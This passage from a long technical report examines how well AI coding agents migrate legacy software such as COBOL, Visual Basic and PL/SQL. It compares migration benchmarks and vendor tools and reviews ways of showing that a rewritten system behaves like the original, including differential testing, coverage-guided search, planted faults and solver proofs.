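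Length explains only part of the pattern. The rewrite of the brand list, which had 926 lines of code, kept 67 percent of its rules, while the rewrite of a feature for negotiating proposals, which had 4,158 lines, kept 92 percent. The negotiation rules were together in well-organised files. In the brand list, the agent missed, among other things, a filter that hides invalid records, which the original programmer had put in the code behind the screen. The agent also tended to miss rules that depended on a setting loaded from the database when the program starts. Before spending any money, an owner could check where each feature's rules are. Features whose rules are in one place are better candidates for a quick rewrite than features whose rules are scattered, even if the scattered ones are shorter.

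The study covers one system, and only two of its features were complex, so the 47 percent is a rough figure. Each feature was also rewritten in a single pass. Alves and colleagues expect rounds of human feedback would have raised the scores. A newer model would probably have raised them too.

### How much newer models have improved

OpenAI published two evaluations on 19 October. Its announcement, *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, concerns languages such as COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic, for which models have had relatively little code to learn from. OpenAI developed the evaluations after developers and business customers reported that coding models often struggled with these languages, according to the Japanese version of the announcement, *学習リソースの少ないプログラミング言語におけるコーディング能力の向上* (2026).

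In MultiLangBench, a model has to build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, compatible with the widely used SQLite. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4 percent of the tests on average, according to Daws (2026), in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*. This is strong evidence that a model can write in unfashionable languages, which Tchourakov and colleagues had considered the bottleneck in April, but weaker evidence about legacy software. SQLite has excellent public documentation, unlike the factory's purchasing screens, and an average over 20 languages can hide a bad result in one of them. OpenAI's other evaluation is closer to the problem that owners of legacy software face, because the model has to move existing COBOL to another language and preserve its behaviour.

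Vals AI, a company that tests models from many developers, has published the fullest results on migration in *Code Migration* (2026), which covers 40 programs. Thirty are command-line programs, which a user runs by typing instructions. Each is written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++, and the agent translates it into the other four languages, which makes 120 migrations. The other ten are COBOL programs, which the agent translates into Java. Some of those are open-source, and others are synthetic business systems that Vals AI built, with batch jobs, terminal screens and stored data.

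The agent works without internet access and submits a program and build instructions. Vals AI then runs hidden tests, about 100 to 400 for each command-line migration. A separate checker gives zero to any submission that calls the original program or contains the expected answers. The score is the average share of hidden tests passed. Vals AI also rates the quality of the code, but this rating does not affect the score.

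As of 29 October, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 led version 1.0 of the benchmark with 69.83 percent, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 68.17 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 67.74 percent.

Vals AI tested old and new models on the same benchmark, so its results give the clearest measure of progress. On the command-line programs, Sonnet 4.6 passed 30.3 percent of tests, Sonnet 5 36.3 percent and Sonnet 5.5 69.8 percent. Anthropic's larger Opus models improved from 35.2 percent with version 4.7 to 65.5 percent with version 5.5, and OpenAI's models improved from 23.8 percent with GPT 5.4 to 67.5 percent with GPT-6 Astra. The Visual Basic study used Opus 4.6, which is older than any Opus model in this comparison, so its scores almost certainly understate what an agent could do with the same features today.

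Newer agents sometimes work much longer. Sonnet 5.5 averaged three hours and 20 minutes per task, at a cost of about $46, whereas the agents in RepoMod-Bench had stopped within 40 minutes. But Astra achieved almost the same score in just under an hour, so working time can't be the whole explanation. A good score doesn't have to be expensive, either. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 65.12 percent for $6.51 a task, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 45.62 percent for 94 cents.

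The choice of target language made hardly any difference. Averaged over all 79 models, the pass rate ranged from 21.9 percent for translations into Rust to 23.1 percent for translations into Java. All five targets are modern languages that models handle well, so this result is consistent with Factory's finding that agents have trouble writing the old ones. It suggests that an owner can choose the new language for other reasons, such as which one the staff know.

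### An odd ceiling on the COBOL scores

Vals AI's overall score for version 1.0 gives the 30 command-line programs three times the weight of the ten COBOL programs. Anyone with the overall score and the command-line score can therefore work out how a model did on COBOL:

COBOL score = 4 × overall score − 3 × command-line score

For Sonnet 5.5, that gives a COBOL score of 4 × 69.83 − 3 × 69.8, or about 70 percent. Mistral Large 4 Preview is much weaker on this benchmark, with only 17.4 percent on the command-line programs, but it also scores 70 percent on COBOL. More than 20 models between these two get the same COBOL score, and no model scores higher. Several others score almost exactly 60 percent.

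The set has ten programs, so the simplest explanation is that all these models passed nearly every test on seven of them and no tests on the other three. Since even weak models did so well on the seven, a fault in the tests or the grading of the other three seems likelier than exceptionally hard COBOL. This is only an inference from rounded averages, but Vals AI did revise its test suites for the next version.

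If the inference is right, it is good news for owners of COBOL, but it complicates Factory's finding. Sonnet 4.6's score on Vals AI's COBOL tasks works out at about 69 percent, while Opus 4.6, a model of the same generation, solved 18.1 percent of Factory's. Newer models therefore can't explain the gap, and the tasks must differ a great deal. Factory's involved mainframe character codes, packed decimals and byte-exact output, and some required the agent to write COBOL as well as read it, whereas Vals AI's required Java. Agents' success with COBOL depends on the task, so a bank should be wary of anyone who offers a single percentage.

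### Why 70 percent and 87 percent are not comparable

Vals AI has since replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1. In the results it announced with the change, Sonnet 5.5 leads with 86.88 percent, followed by Opus 5.5 with 81.01 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 80.58 percent. The same Sonnet 5.5 scored 17 points lower on version 1.0 a few weeks earlier, so the difference does not reflect an improvement in the model.

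Vals AI also moved the benchmark to a harness called Pi and revised the tests at the same time. A better harness can help a model produce a better program, while corrected or easier tests can raise the mark for the same program, so it is impossible to tell from the two averages how much each change contributed. If three COBOL programs really were impossible to score on in version 1.0, repairing them could have added at most 7.5 points, since they were three of 40 equally weighted programs, and more than half of Sonnet 5.5's gain would still be unexplained.

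The change also affected some models more than others. Sonnet 5.5 gained 17 points, Opus 5.5 gained 14 and Astra gained 13, while Gemini 4 Argon dropped out of the top three. Gaps of a few points between leading models evidently depend on the harness and the tests as well as the models, so they are a poor basis for an owner's choice of supplier.

The 86.88 percent is probably still the highest score. Vals AI later tested Claude Fable 5.2, which came first on its overall index of AI ability, but did not list Code Migration among the four component benchmarks on which that model came first.

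### How often is the whole program right?

A model could have an average score in the eighties without fully reproducing a single program. In Vals AI's version 1.0 results, GPT-6 Astra averaged 67.5 percent. It passed at least half of the hidden tests on 89 of the 120 command-line migrations and at least 65 percent on 78, but it did not pass every test on any of them. Claude Fable 5 averaged 60.1 percent and reached those two thresholds on fewer migrations, 73 and 64, but it fully reproduced six programs. Vals AI describes it as the only model to have fully reproduced any.

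Six out of 120 is 5 percent, and that figure may be out of date. The same passage ranks Astra first and doesn't mention Sonnet 5.5, which had a higher average, so Vals AI may have written it before testing the newest models. The announcement of version 1.1 gives only averages. Sonnet 5.5 may well finish more programs than Fable 5 did, but we can't tell from its average of 86.88 percent, because Astra had a higher average than Fable 5 and finished none.

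The Visual Basic study found the same gap between average and complete success. Average equivalence was 80 percent when each of the 12 features counted equally, but 70 percent when each of the 331 instructions counted equally, because the least equivalent features were also the largest. Only one feature was fully equivalent, a small one for recording how much electricity or water each meter's contract allows.

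Simple probability explains why complete success is so much rarer. The purchase requests contained 72 instructions. Suppose that an agent had a 99 percent chance of preserving each one, and that every instruction was independent of the others. The chance that all 72 survived would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 72 times:

0.99⁷² ≈ 0.48

So an agent that gets each instruction right 99 percent of the time would preserve all 72 in this feature slightly less than half the time. Its chance of preserving all 331 instructions in the study would be about 4 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of preserving all 72, it would need to get each one right about 99.85 percent of the time.

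Real mistakes are not independent. In the feature that calculates consumption, the agent left out the whole procedure for approving meter readings, losing all its instructions at once. When mistakes cluster, they affect fewer features, so for a given average survival rate, the chance of a complete feature is higher than the formula suggests. The formula still does reasonably well on the six simple features. About 91 percent of their instructions survived, which would predict roughly two complete features, and there was one.

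A failed test is also a poor measure of how much harm the fault would do. One failure might be a misspelled help message and another a bill sent to the wrong customer, but both lower the score by the same amount. A program that fails 2 percent of its tests could be ready after an afternoon's work or dangerous to use, and someone has to look at the failures to find out which.

These benchmarks are harder than a real project in one way, because the agent must submit its work without seeing the tests. Sumner's agents could see which tests Bun was failing. With good tests, a team can treat a rewrite that scores 87 percent as a promising draft and work through the failures.

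## Do general coding agents suffice, or does each old platform need its own tools?

For most old systems, the language model no longer needs to be specialised. A general coding agent can read COBOL or Fortran and write good code in many modern languages. It still needs a machine that can run the old program, and facts about the organisation's code that no model has been trained on. Today's specialised products mostly supply these, and use general models for much of the reading and writing of code.

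### One model for many languages

In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) gave agents built on five models the same 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Models have seen much less code in some of these languages than in others. One large public collection holds about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less of OCaml. Yet the agents solved about as many problems in OCaml as in Python. The one clear exception was Gemma, a small Google model, which did much worse in OCaml.

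However, after adjusting for the difficulty of each problem, Wu and colleagues found that agents produced 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens (the units of text vendors charge for) in OCaml, the rarer language, as in Python. The agents kept writing code that would not compile, and sometimes solved a problem in Python before translating the solution. An owner can accept a bill 69 percent higher. But the agents were solving short contest problems, and they had a working compiler and could run all the tests, which is often not possible with legacy software.

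OpenAI's results in 20 languages and Vals AI's on moving COBOL to Java also suggest that one model can serve many platforms.

### Languages with little public code

Most COBOL is private, so models have seen little of it. For *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for COBOL and collected 31,492 programs that compiled, about 38 million tokens. General code models train on trillions of tokens, roughly a hundred thousand times as much.

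This shortage affects writing COBOL far more than reading it. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly translated 85 percent of 143 short COBOL programs into Java, but only 2 percent of the matching Java programs into COBOL. Dau and colleagues then gave a small open model extra training on COBOL, most of which GPT-4o had produced by translating Java. The trained model correctly translated 35 percent of the Java programs into COBOL, but was no better than GPT-4o at translating COBOL into Java. So the training would have helped an owner who wanted to keep the billing program in COBOL, but would hardly have helped one who wanted to move it to another language.

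The benefit of training was limited even in COBOL. On 46 harder tasks that imitate business software, the trained model solved two and the best general model solved one. General models have since improved without such training, and by April GPT-5.3-Codex could solve a third of Factory's COBOL tasks.

Some companies have invented languages for their own use, which models have never seen. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) used two very new languages, Gleam and MoonBit, as stand-ins. Four older models solved 59 to 89 percent of hard problems in Python and Java, 27 to 84 percent in less common languages such as R and Racket, and 0 to 1 percent in the two new ones. Extra training on the little public code available raised that to about 15 percent. A second method, which added the new knowledge without damaging a model's ability to follow instructions,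 raised it above 25 percent. The models had one attempt at each problem and no compiler, so a current agent with a compiler and a manual would probably do much better, but a company with its own language would probably still need to do some preparation.

Written instructions can sometimes replace training. Itaú Unibanco tried other agents before it used Devin to change its tax IDs. Those agents wrote lines past COBOL's 72-column limit and mishandled COMP variables, which store numbers in binary, so the code broke on the mainframe. According to Cognition, the bank's experts then wrote these constraints into a playbook for Devin, and the bank finished three months before the government's deadline with no errors in production. The other agents apparently had no playbook, so this is better evidence for writing one than for choosing Devin.

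### Programs the agent cannot run

On a mainframe, a billing program depends on a script in job control language, which specifies the programs to run, their order and the files they use. A cash-machine program needs a transaction manager such as CICS, which passes it each customer's request, and a database such as Db2. Coding agents usually work on Linux machines, which have none of this. GnuCOBOL runs plain COBOL on Linux, so Cognition goes a little too far in concluding that agents can read COBOL but can't run or test it. However, GnuCOBOL doesn't supply the surrounding mainframe software.

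Recorded inputs and outputs avoid the problem for batch work, as they did for the car manufacturer's customs workflow, because the agent never has to run the COBOL. Cognition says batch work makes up 30 to 50 percent of COBOL migrations, but gives no source.

Transactional work is harder because the correct answer depends on more than the request. When a customer asks for £50, the answer depends on the balance, any limits on the account, and whether someone else is withdrawing from it at the same moment. Cognition argues that these systems have no isolated place to experiment and no clean pairs of inputs and outputs. Banks keep test copies of their systems, but somebody has to connect the agent to one and fill it with realistic accounts. A better model would not remove that work, so Cognition's April judgement is less out of date than most statements about what agents can do.

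IBM connects its coding agent, Bob, to the old platform. *IBM Bob advances agentic software development with Premium Packages* (Sundaresan and Kwok, 2026) describes a connection to IBM i, a family of business computers whose programs are often written in the language RPG. Through it, Bob can read the source code where it is stored, compile it, query the database and run tests. Bob can also start builds on a mainframe. This access restores the agent's feedback from compiling and testing, but IBM gives no results for migrating a transactional system this way.

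### Code that only the company has seen

A translated program usually has to fit into a company's own framework, which no public model has been trained on. *LegacyTranslate* (Moti, Soudani and van der Kogel, 2026) studies a European financial institution that is moving 2.5 million lines of PL/SQL to Java. PL/SQL is Oracle's language for programs that run inside a database. The institution's engineers had already designed the new Java system, with shared libraries that every translated program must use.

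The test covered 68 PL/SQL programs, averaging about 100 lines, which engineers had also translated by hand. For each one, a search tool found the three most similar programs in a separate set of 68 hand translations and gave them to the model. If the model's translation failed to compile or pass its tests, a second agent chose relevant entries from 80 descriptions of internal interfaces, and a third agent used those entries and the compiler's error messages to repair the code.

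| What the model received | Compiled | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The PL/SQL program alone | 0% | 0% |
| Three random example translations | 1.5% | 0% |
| Three similar example translations | 45.6% | 30.9% |
| Similar examples, then interface descriptions and repair | 52.9% | 33.8% |

Moti and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that almost nothing compiles without explicit information about the internal interfaces. Similar examples were enough to make 31 of the 68 programs compile, and the interface descriptions and repairs together added only five. The examples presumably worked so well because they showed the interfaces in use.

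The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, was small. A current agent with access to the Java libraries could search them itself, so an owner may no longer need a special search tool. Somebody still has to design the new framework and translate the first few dozen programs well enough for an agent to use as examples.

### Finding everything in a large program

General agents also tend to miss parts of large systems. Swimm, a company that sells tools for analysing legacy code, tested this on two COBOL programs that the US government had used to calculate Medicare payments, one for hospice care (4,692 lines) and one for outpatient care (18,835 lines). *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*, by Swimm's chief technology officer, Rosenbaum, describes the test. His team removed the comments, then had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 extract the business rules from each program in three separate runs,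 using a prompt of about 800 words.

The team measured coverage as the share of COBOL paragraphs (named blocks of code) that the output mentioned by name. Claude Code mentioned 69 to 86 percent of them on the smaller program but only 24 to 35 percent on the larger. None of the three runs on the larger program extracted any rule from the main payment paragraph, which determines whether Medicare pays a claim and caps the patient's share.

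The rules that Claude Code did extract also contained errors. Swimm checked 280 rules from the best run on the smaller program and found 20 with meaningless descriptions, 11 with a missing condition and seven with a wrong attribution, such as the wrong year. If no rule had two of these faults, about one in seven was defective. One payment rate applied only if a claim had more than zero and fewer than 32 units of care. Claude Code left out the lower limit, so a program based on its description would also pay claims with zero units. On the larger program, Claude Code extracted between 140 and 226 rules, depending on the run. The run with the most rules had nine wrong dollar amounts, including $1,300 for a limit of $1,288.

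*Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness on questions about the same outpatient program. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98.4 percent correctly when it could choose from a list, but 62.3 percent when it had to write its own answer. With 512,000 tokens of input, it answered 32.0 percent correctly. A high multiple-choice score is therefore poor evidence that a model can document a large system.

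Rosenbaum argues that an agent which decides what to read next can never guarantee that it has read everything, and that a better prompt won't fix this. He is right about the guarantee, but a short script can list every paragraph in a program, and the harness can then assign each one to an agent, much as Mistral did with its Fortran routines. Swimm didn't try this, and its runs used about 70 tool calls each. Rosenbaum also doesn't give results for Swimm's own product on the same two programs.

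A text search can give the wrong answer to even a simple question about old code. *Bob meets the mainframe*, by Muschal, Dangeville and Liesche, describes an example from IBM, which sells an alternative to the general model it tested. IBM asked a leading general model how many of the 233 programs in a COBOL application call a certain date routine. The correct answer is 30. The model searched for direct calls and answered 13. After a prompt about indirect calls, it answered 29, missing a program whose file had an unexpected name. The next day it answered 31, because it counted a program that contains the routine's name but never calls it. A team that relied on the second answer when changing the routine would leave one caller untested.

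A parser would get this right every time, but that doesn't necessarily make a specialised product essential. The group at Fowler's retreat had agents clone an entire COBOL compiler in three days, and a parser is only the first stage of a compiler, so an agent could probably write its own parser if asked. The parser would then hardly count as special preparation, any more than a script a new programmer writes in their first week.

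Parsers cannot resolve some calls, because the program chooses which routine to call while it is running. IBM lets customers describe their own calling conventions in configuration files, and uses the debugger to record which routines run. Someone has to set up both at each site.

### Specialised and general tools on the same programs

*LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, January 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested five systems on writing documentation for 200 COBOL programs. A script extracted testable statements from each document, for instance that the program calculates a premium by multiplying a base rate by a risk factor, then ran the original program to see whether they were true. These checks make up 50 percent of the overall score, coverage of the code 30 percent, and the quality of the document 20 percent.

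| System | Kind | Overall score | Checked statements | Coverage | Document quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy Insights | Specialised | 92% | 90% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 90% | 91% | 96% | 78% |
| AWS Transform | Specialised | 88% | 91% | 98% | 68% |
| IBM Granite 13B | Small IBM model | 87% | 90% | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | General | 86% | 89% | 92% | 71% |

Nikita and Thiyagarajan conclude that specialised tools significantly outperform general ones, but Sonnet 4, a general model, scored higher than the specialised AWS Transform. Legacy Insights came first because of its score for document quality, which is based on required headings, line references and a suitable reading level. Without that component, and with the other two weighted as before, AWS Transform would score 93.6 percent, Sonnet 4 92.9 and Legacy Insights 91.5. Those differences are too small to show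 that either kind of tool is better.

The programs also suited general models. They came from public samples, which the models may have seen in training, and none had more than 5,000 lines. The benchmark couldn't run the parts that used a database or transaction manager, so it compared the documentation for those parts with fixed patterns. It therefore provides little evidence about the large, private mainframe systems that vendors designed the specialised tools for.

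Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6 are several versions old. More recent evidence comes mainly from vendors' descriptions of their own products, and nobody seems to have published an independent test of IBM Bob or AWS Transform against a late-2026 general agent on the same old system. An owner could run such a test on a system whose staff already know the answers, and IBM suggests checking Bob on that kind of system.

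### What IBM Bob and AWS Transform add

IBM's Bob is a general coding agent. Mikhaleva, a member of IBM's Champions programme for outside advocates, writes in *Nobody Knows What CSTNM Means. IBM Bob Was Built for That File* (2026) that it sends each job to one of several models, including Anthropic's Claude, Mistral's models and IBM's own Granite. IBM sells separate optional packages for Java, IBM i and mainframes. Sundaresan and Kwok explain that each needs its own knowledge, tools and way of working.

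The mainframe package scans the source code and job scripts and builds a database of which programs call each other and where each value goes. Bob's model queries this database instead of searching the text, so it should find the same 30 callers every time. IBM lists support for COBOL, PL/I (another old business language), assembler and two scripting languages.

The package also helps with cryptic variable names, such as C-M or M-CAP. It ranks variables by how much they affect the program, has the model draft business descriptions of the most important ones, and lets a person correct them. Muschal and colleagues found that describing the top 10 to 20 variables in each program was enough to noticeably improve the model's understanding.

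AWS Transform, a product from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers two ways to move software off a mainframe. *Reimagining mainframe applications with AWS Transform and Claude Code* calls the first "refactor". A converter translates COBOL into Java by fixed rules, so it produces the same Java each time, and it keeps the old program's structure. The result is predictable but may be as hard to change as the C++ from Mistral's first attempt.

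On the other route, "reimagine", AWS Transform extracts the business rules, and a general agent such as Claude Code writes a new system from them. Each rule has a number and an expected result. For example, if the user chooses a monthly report, the program must set the start date to the first of the month and the end date to the last. Before writing any code, Claude Code turns the rules into a detailed specification, which a software architect or an expert on the application must check and approve. The new code carries each rule's number, so a reviewer can trace the code back to the COBOL.

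AWS (2026) combined these stages into a single workflow in June. A newer AWS agent, released in preview, derives acceptance tests from the approved requirements before it writes the code. AWS claims that pointing a general agent at the old code could not replace AWS's own analysis, but it doesn't report a comparison.

A list of rules may not be enough to build from, either. Mechanical Orchard's *Why we integrated AWS Transform's business into Imogen* argues that the rules need more detail, and tests that compare the old system's behaviour with the new one's. Otherwise, an owner may not discover what is missing until cutover, when live work moves to the new system. Mechanical Orchard sells a product for this testing and rewriting, but the missing payment paragraph in Swimm's test shows why the objection is reasonable.

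### What carries over to the next project

For Easytrieve, an old and less common language for producing reports, AWS instructs users to prepare a folder containing the source code, the manual, a guide to turning each Easytrieve construct into Java, and mainframe data from before and after processing. Another Easytrieve customer can reuse the manual and most of the guide, but has to supply its own code and data.

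The same division applies to most of the preparation in this field.

| Preparation | What carries over | What each new system still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and dependency map | The parser, for other systems in that language | A new map, plus support for any home-made extensions |
| Platform connection | The software, for other sites with that platform | Servers, logins and permission to run code |
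| Translation rules | Rules for that pair of languages | House style and the design of the new system |
| Private interfaces and examples | Usually only later parts of the same migration | Descriptions of the company's libraries and some good hand translations |
| Data dictionary and business rules | The method of producing them | Definitions and rules that the organisation's own staff have checked |
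| Recorded inputs and outputs | The scripts that collect them, on similar platforms | The data itself |

Even the reusable parts have narrow limits. AWS's *Modernization of mainframe applications* lists separate file types for Fujitsu mainframes, which have their own screen and database formats, so a tool that handles COBOL on an IBM machine may need more work to handle it on another make. AWS directs customers on the "reimagine" route to a customisable version of its product for languages other than COBOL and PL/I, and to a different company for converting assembler. IBM's mainframe package includes ready-made scanners, but IBM's *Prerequisites* require each customer to configure an analysis server and make their own source code available.

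The parts that carry over are also likely to become easier to build, since agents can write parsers and draft translation rules. The rest depends on people who know the organisation. In RedMonk's *Bob for IBM Z* (2026), an interview that IBM sponsored, Rich Larin, who directs mainframe development tools at IBM, says he thinks anything that has been around for decades needs specialised tools, almost regardless of its language.

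A team can therefore start the Java 7 service with a general agent, a compiler and the company's own libraries. The Fortran simulator needs little more if a physicist can choose which values to compare. The purchasing screens need a Windows machine, a test database and someone who knows the approval rules, but not a special model. The COBOL billing program needs the most preparation, but because it runs in batches, an agent can work from stored call records and the bills produced from them. A cash-machine system would also need a realistic test copy of the mainframe environment, which the bank must provide whichever agent it buys.

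## How can anyone show that the new system behaves like the old one?

Suppose a bank's COBOL program pays interest of 1.75 percent on a balance of £150.00. The exact answer is £2.625, but the program has room for only two decimal places. Unless the programmer asked for rounding, COBOL drops the extra digit and stores £2.62. An agent translates the program into Java that rounds half up, as most people learn to do at school, and the new program stores £2.63.

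A test suite can easily miss this. Interest at 1.75 percent is exactly 7p on every £4, so the two versions agree on any whole-pound balance divisible by four. That includes £100, £200, £500 and £1,000, the sort of balances people pick when they write tests. On real balances, with their odd pence, the versions would disagree about half the time. A bank with a million accounts would pay out roughly £5,000 more than before every time it ran the program.

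### Why nobody can test every input

Real programs read dozens of fields, plus whatever is in the database, so a team cannot test every possible input. If the only input were one seven-digit amount, trying all ten million values would take ten seconds at a million tests a second. With a second seven-digit amount, there would be 10¹⁴ pairs to test, which would take about three years. Adding a third would increase the time to about 32 million years.

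Every test suite is therefore a sample, and its chance of finding a fault depends on how many inputs reveal that fault. Ten random balances would miss the rounding fault only about one time in a thousand, but other faults are much harder to find. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) gives the example of a simplified tax program that charges 24 percent on incomes up to and including 191,950, and 32 percent above that. A translation that writes "less than" instead of "less than or equal to" charges someone on exactly 191,950 an extra 15,356. If it makes the same mistake at the two lower thresholds, it gives wrong answers for three of the ten billion incomes that the field can hold. A million random incomes would have about one chance in 3,300 of including any of those three. A tester can read the thresholds in the code and test those values directly, but must first notice that they matter.

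Teams have five main ways to look for such faults, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | How it works | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded outputs | Run the new program on stored inputs and compare its outputs with the old ones | Anything that did not happen during the recording |
| Differential testing with generated inputs | Run both programs on invented inputs | Code that the invented inputs never reach |
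| Coverage-guided search | Keep changing the inputs until they reach untested code | Faults that appear only with particular values |
| Solver-based proof | Have a solver look for any input on which the outputs differ | Whatever the mathematical model of the program omits |
| Parallel run | Let both systems process live work side by side | Events that do not occur during the run |

### Recorded and generated inputs

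A phone company could store a month of call records, the tariffs and balances at the start of that month, and the bills that the COBOL program produced, then run the new system on the same data and compare its bills. The inputs are realistic, and a month of real balances would reveal the bank's interest fault at once. But a recording made in March would not test the Christmas tariff, and most of a million ordinary bills would test the same few rules.

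Generated inputs can cover situations that the recording lacks, provided the old program still runs. The team then has to decide what counts as a difference. Two bills that differ only in when they were printed should count as the same. For the Fortran simulator, a physicist has to set a tolerance for tiny numerical differences. A tolerance that suits a simulator can be far too loose for a bank. A 1 percent tolerance, for example, would hide the 0.4 percent difference between £2.62 and £2.63.

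A team with neither recordings nor a working copy of the old program can still check relationships between outputs, a method called metamorphic testing. On a plain tariff, for instance, adding a call should never reduce the bill. The method finds only faults that break one of the chosen relationships, and the interest fault would probably break none of them.

### The Locksmith Loop

Random inputs rarely reach the unusual parts of a program, which may run only if a file is empty and a customer has a particular status code. Coverage-guided search records which parts of the code each test reaches and favours inputs that reach new ones. Coverage is usually measured as branch coverage, the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests exercise. An IF statement has two outcomes, so tests in which the condition is always true cover half of them.

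*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind at American Express, called the Locksmith Loop.

1. A conventional translator with fixed rules converts the COBOL into Java, with one Java method for each COBOL paragraph.
2. Stand-ins replace the files, databases and other programs that the COBOL and the Java would normally use. The tests control what the stand-ins reply, and both versions can run on an ordinary computer.
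3. Six search algorithms invent inputs and replies. One tries every pair of values, because a COBOL condition often depends on two fields together. Another learns which values tend to reach new branches.
4. When two rounds in a row reach nothing new, an analyser picks a paragraph that no test has entered and works out which conditions block the way.
5. An AI agent proposes a way past the block, such as forcing the value that a file would have returned. The same change goes into both the COBOL and the Java.
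6. A comparison program runs both versions and checks which paragraphs they entered, which outside operations they requested and in what order, and the final values of their variables. The change survives only if it adds coverage and the versions still agree. The search then starts again from the newly opened code.

If the old and new versions behave differently, the agent can also propose a repair to the translator, so that the repair applies wherever the same pattern occurs. The comparison program, not the agent, determines whether a repair has worked.

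Ferenczi and colleagues tried the loop on three programs.

| Program | Lines | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-source sample | 430 | 96.8% |
| Medium open-source sample | 924 | 74.0% |
| Production-like batch program | 4,114 | 91.90% |

Coverage was nearly complete for only one of the two open-source programs, although the paper describes it as nearly complete for both. On the production-like program, searching through inputs reached 110 of the 142 paragraphs, and the forced changes reached another 25. The Java matched the COBOL in all 166 test cases.

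Some of the 91.90 percent coverage comes from altered copies of the program that force paragraphs to run. Those tests show that a paragraph behaves the same once it runs, but the normal route to it may remain untested. Coverage also does not guarantee that a test will detect a fault. Incomes of 30,000, 75,000, 150,000 and 250,000 exercise every branch of the tax program, yet the faulty translation gives the correct result for all four. Ferenczi and colleagues accept that their test suite is not enough on its own for an owner to approve a migration.

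### Planting faults to test the tests

Planting faults in a program is one way to check whether a test suite would notice them. Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, did this in October with a successor to the Locksmith Loop, on a 33,429-line COBOL program. The new method starts at an untested branch and works backwards through the paragraphs that lead to it, looking for inputs at the program's entry point that would reach the branch. A test counts towards coverage only if it runs from the start of the program.

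The method produced 849 tests, which covered 78.1 percent of the branches. The first 50 covered 47.8 percent. The team found and fixed 61 defects in the translation, and by the end the Java matched the COBOL on all 849 tests. The whole comparison takes about 12 minutes to run.

The team then made 450 copies of the Java, each with one planted defect, such as a deleted write or a changed rounding rule. The tests caught 47.6 percent of them, including every deleted write and every deleted call to a paragraph in the code they ran. They missed the rounding and precision defects, so the interest fault from the bank could have gone undetected even with perfect agreement on 849 tests.

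Some of the planted defects were in code that no test reached. For tens of thousands of writes and calls, the comparison checked that the operation happened but not what data the program sent. Inputs chosen to reach new branches also probably produce few awkward fractions.

An owner who hears that tests cover 78 percent of a migrated program and found no mismatches with the old one should ask how many deliberately planted faults the same tests caught. Measuring this takes little work, because an agent can list places to plant faults and a script can run the tests on each faulty copy of the program.

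### Proof with a solver

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Blain's IRONPROOF, a tool in which Blain has a financial interest, attempts this for COBOL that it translates into Python. It first converts the COBOL into an internal representation, which is a structured list of the program's variables and statements. Fixed rules generate Python from that. The tool then turns both the representation and the Python into formulas that share the same unknown inputs, and gives a solver called Z3 one question:

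Is there an input x for which COBOL(x) ≠ Python(x)?

If Z3 proves that no such input exists within the permitted range, the tool issues a certificate that anyone can recheck with another solver. Otherwise, Z3 returns the input as a counterexample, which for the faulty tax program was an income of 191,950, along with the two different tax bills. IRONPROOF can also send the counterexample to a language model to repair the Python, with up to two attempts. Blain describes this repair loop but has not evaluated it.

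The benchmark contains 2,345 COBOL programs, and 782 of them had at least one output that the solver could handle. IRONPROOF proved 606 of those 782 (77.5 percent) equivalent, but Blain had written or generated most of the 606. On programs by other people, the tool proved 153 of 291 (52.6 percent) equivalent.

The proofs add even less than that suggests. Of the 606 programs, 540 take no input, so each has only one possible run, and a single test would have covered it. Only 14 of the proofs concern an output that depends on an input that can vary, which is where a proof can do something that testing can't.

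This is because IRONPROOF does not handle many features that are common in old business programs. Its solver's formulas leave out loops, file access, database queries, calls to other programs and GO TO. The tool also does not handle tables, packed decimals, storage areas that share the same memory, named conditions, sorting or text manipulation. On two public collections of business software with 75 programs between them, it could not model any program from end to end, and it modelled only one of their 712 paragraphs. It could do very little with the phone company's billing program.

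The proof also concerns IRONPROOF's representation of the COBOL, which may differ from what the COBOL does when it runs. If the parser misreads a statement, both sides of the comparison can contain the same misreading, and the proof still succeeds. In August, Blain ran 49 programs by other people under GnuCOBOL, all of which an earlier version of the tool had proved equivalent to their Python versions. In 24 of them, the Python disagreed with the COBOL on at least one value the proof was supposed to cover. The main cause was that COBOL truncates numbers, while the formulas treat them as having unlimited digits. In the interest example, the solver would calculate £2.625 on both sides and find no difference, although the COBOL stores £2.62. Blain has not yet repeated this check on the current version.

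Other languages have the same gap between a program and its model. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that translates Rust programs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proofs apply to the Lean version, so the system uses differential testing to check that this version behaves like the Rust original. A COBOL team could also combine proofs with differential testing in this way.

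The proofs are becoming easier to write. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one expert directing a group of agents moved a C compiler and its correctness proof from one proof language to another in about six weeks. The expert gave technical direction in only three of 1,071 interactions with the agents. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write faster versions of existing programs and prove that they are equivalent to the originals. But both projects depended on a precise mathematical account of what the program means. Somebody would have to write one for the bank's dialect of COBOL, its database and its transaction manager before agents could prove much about a cash-machine system.

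### Running both systems on live work

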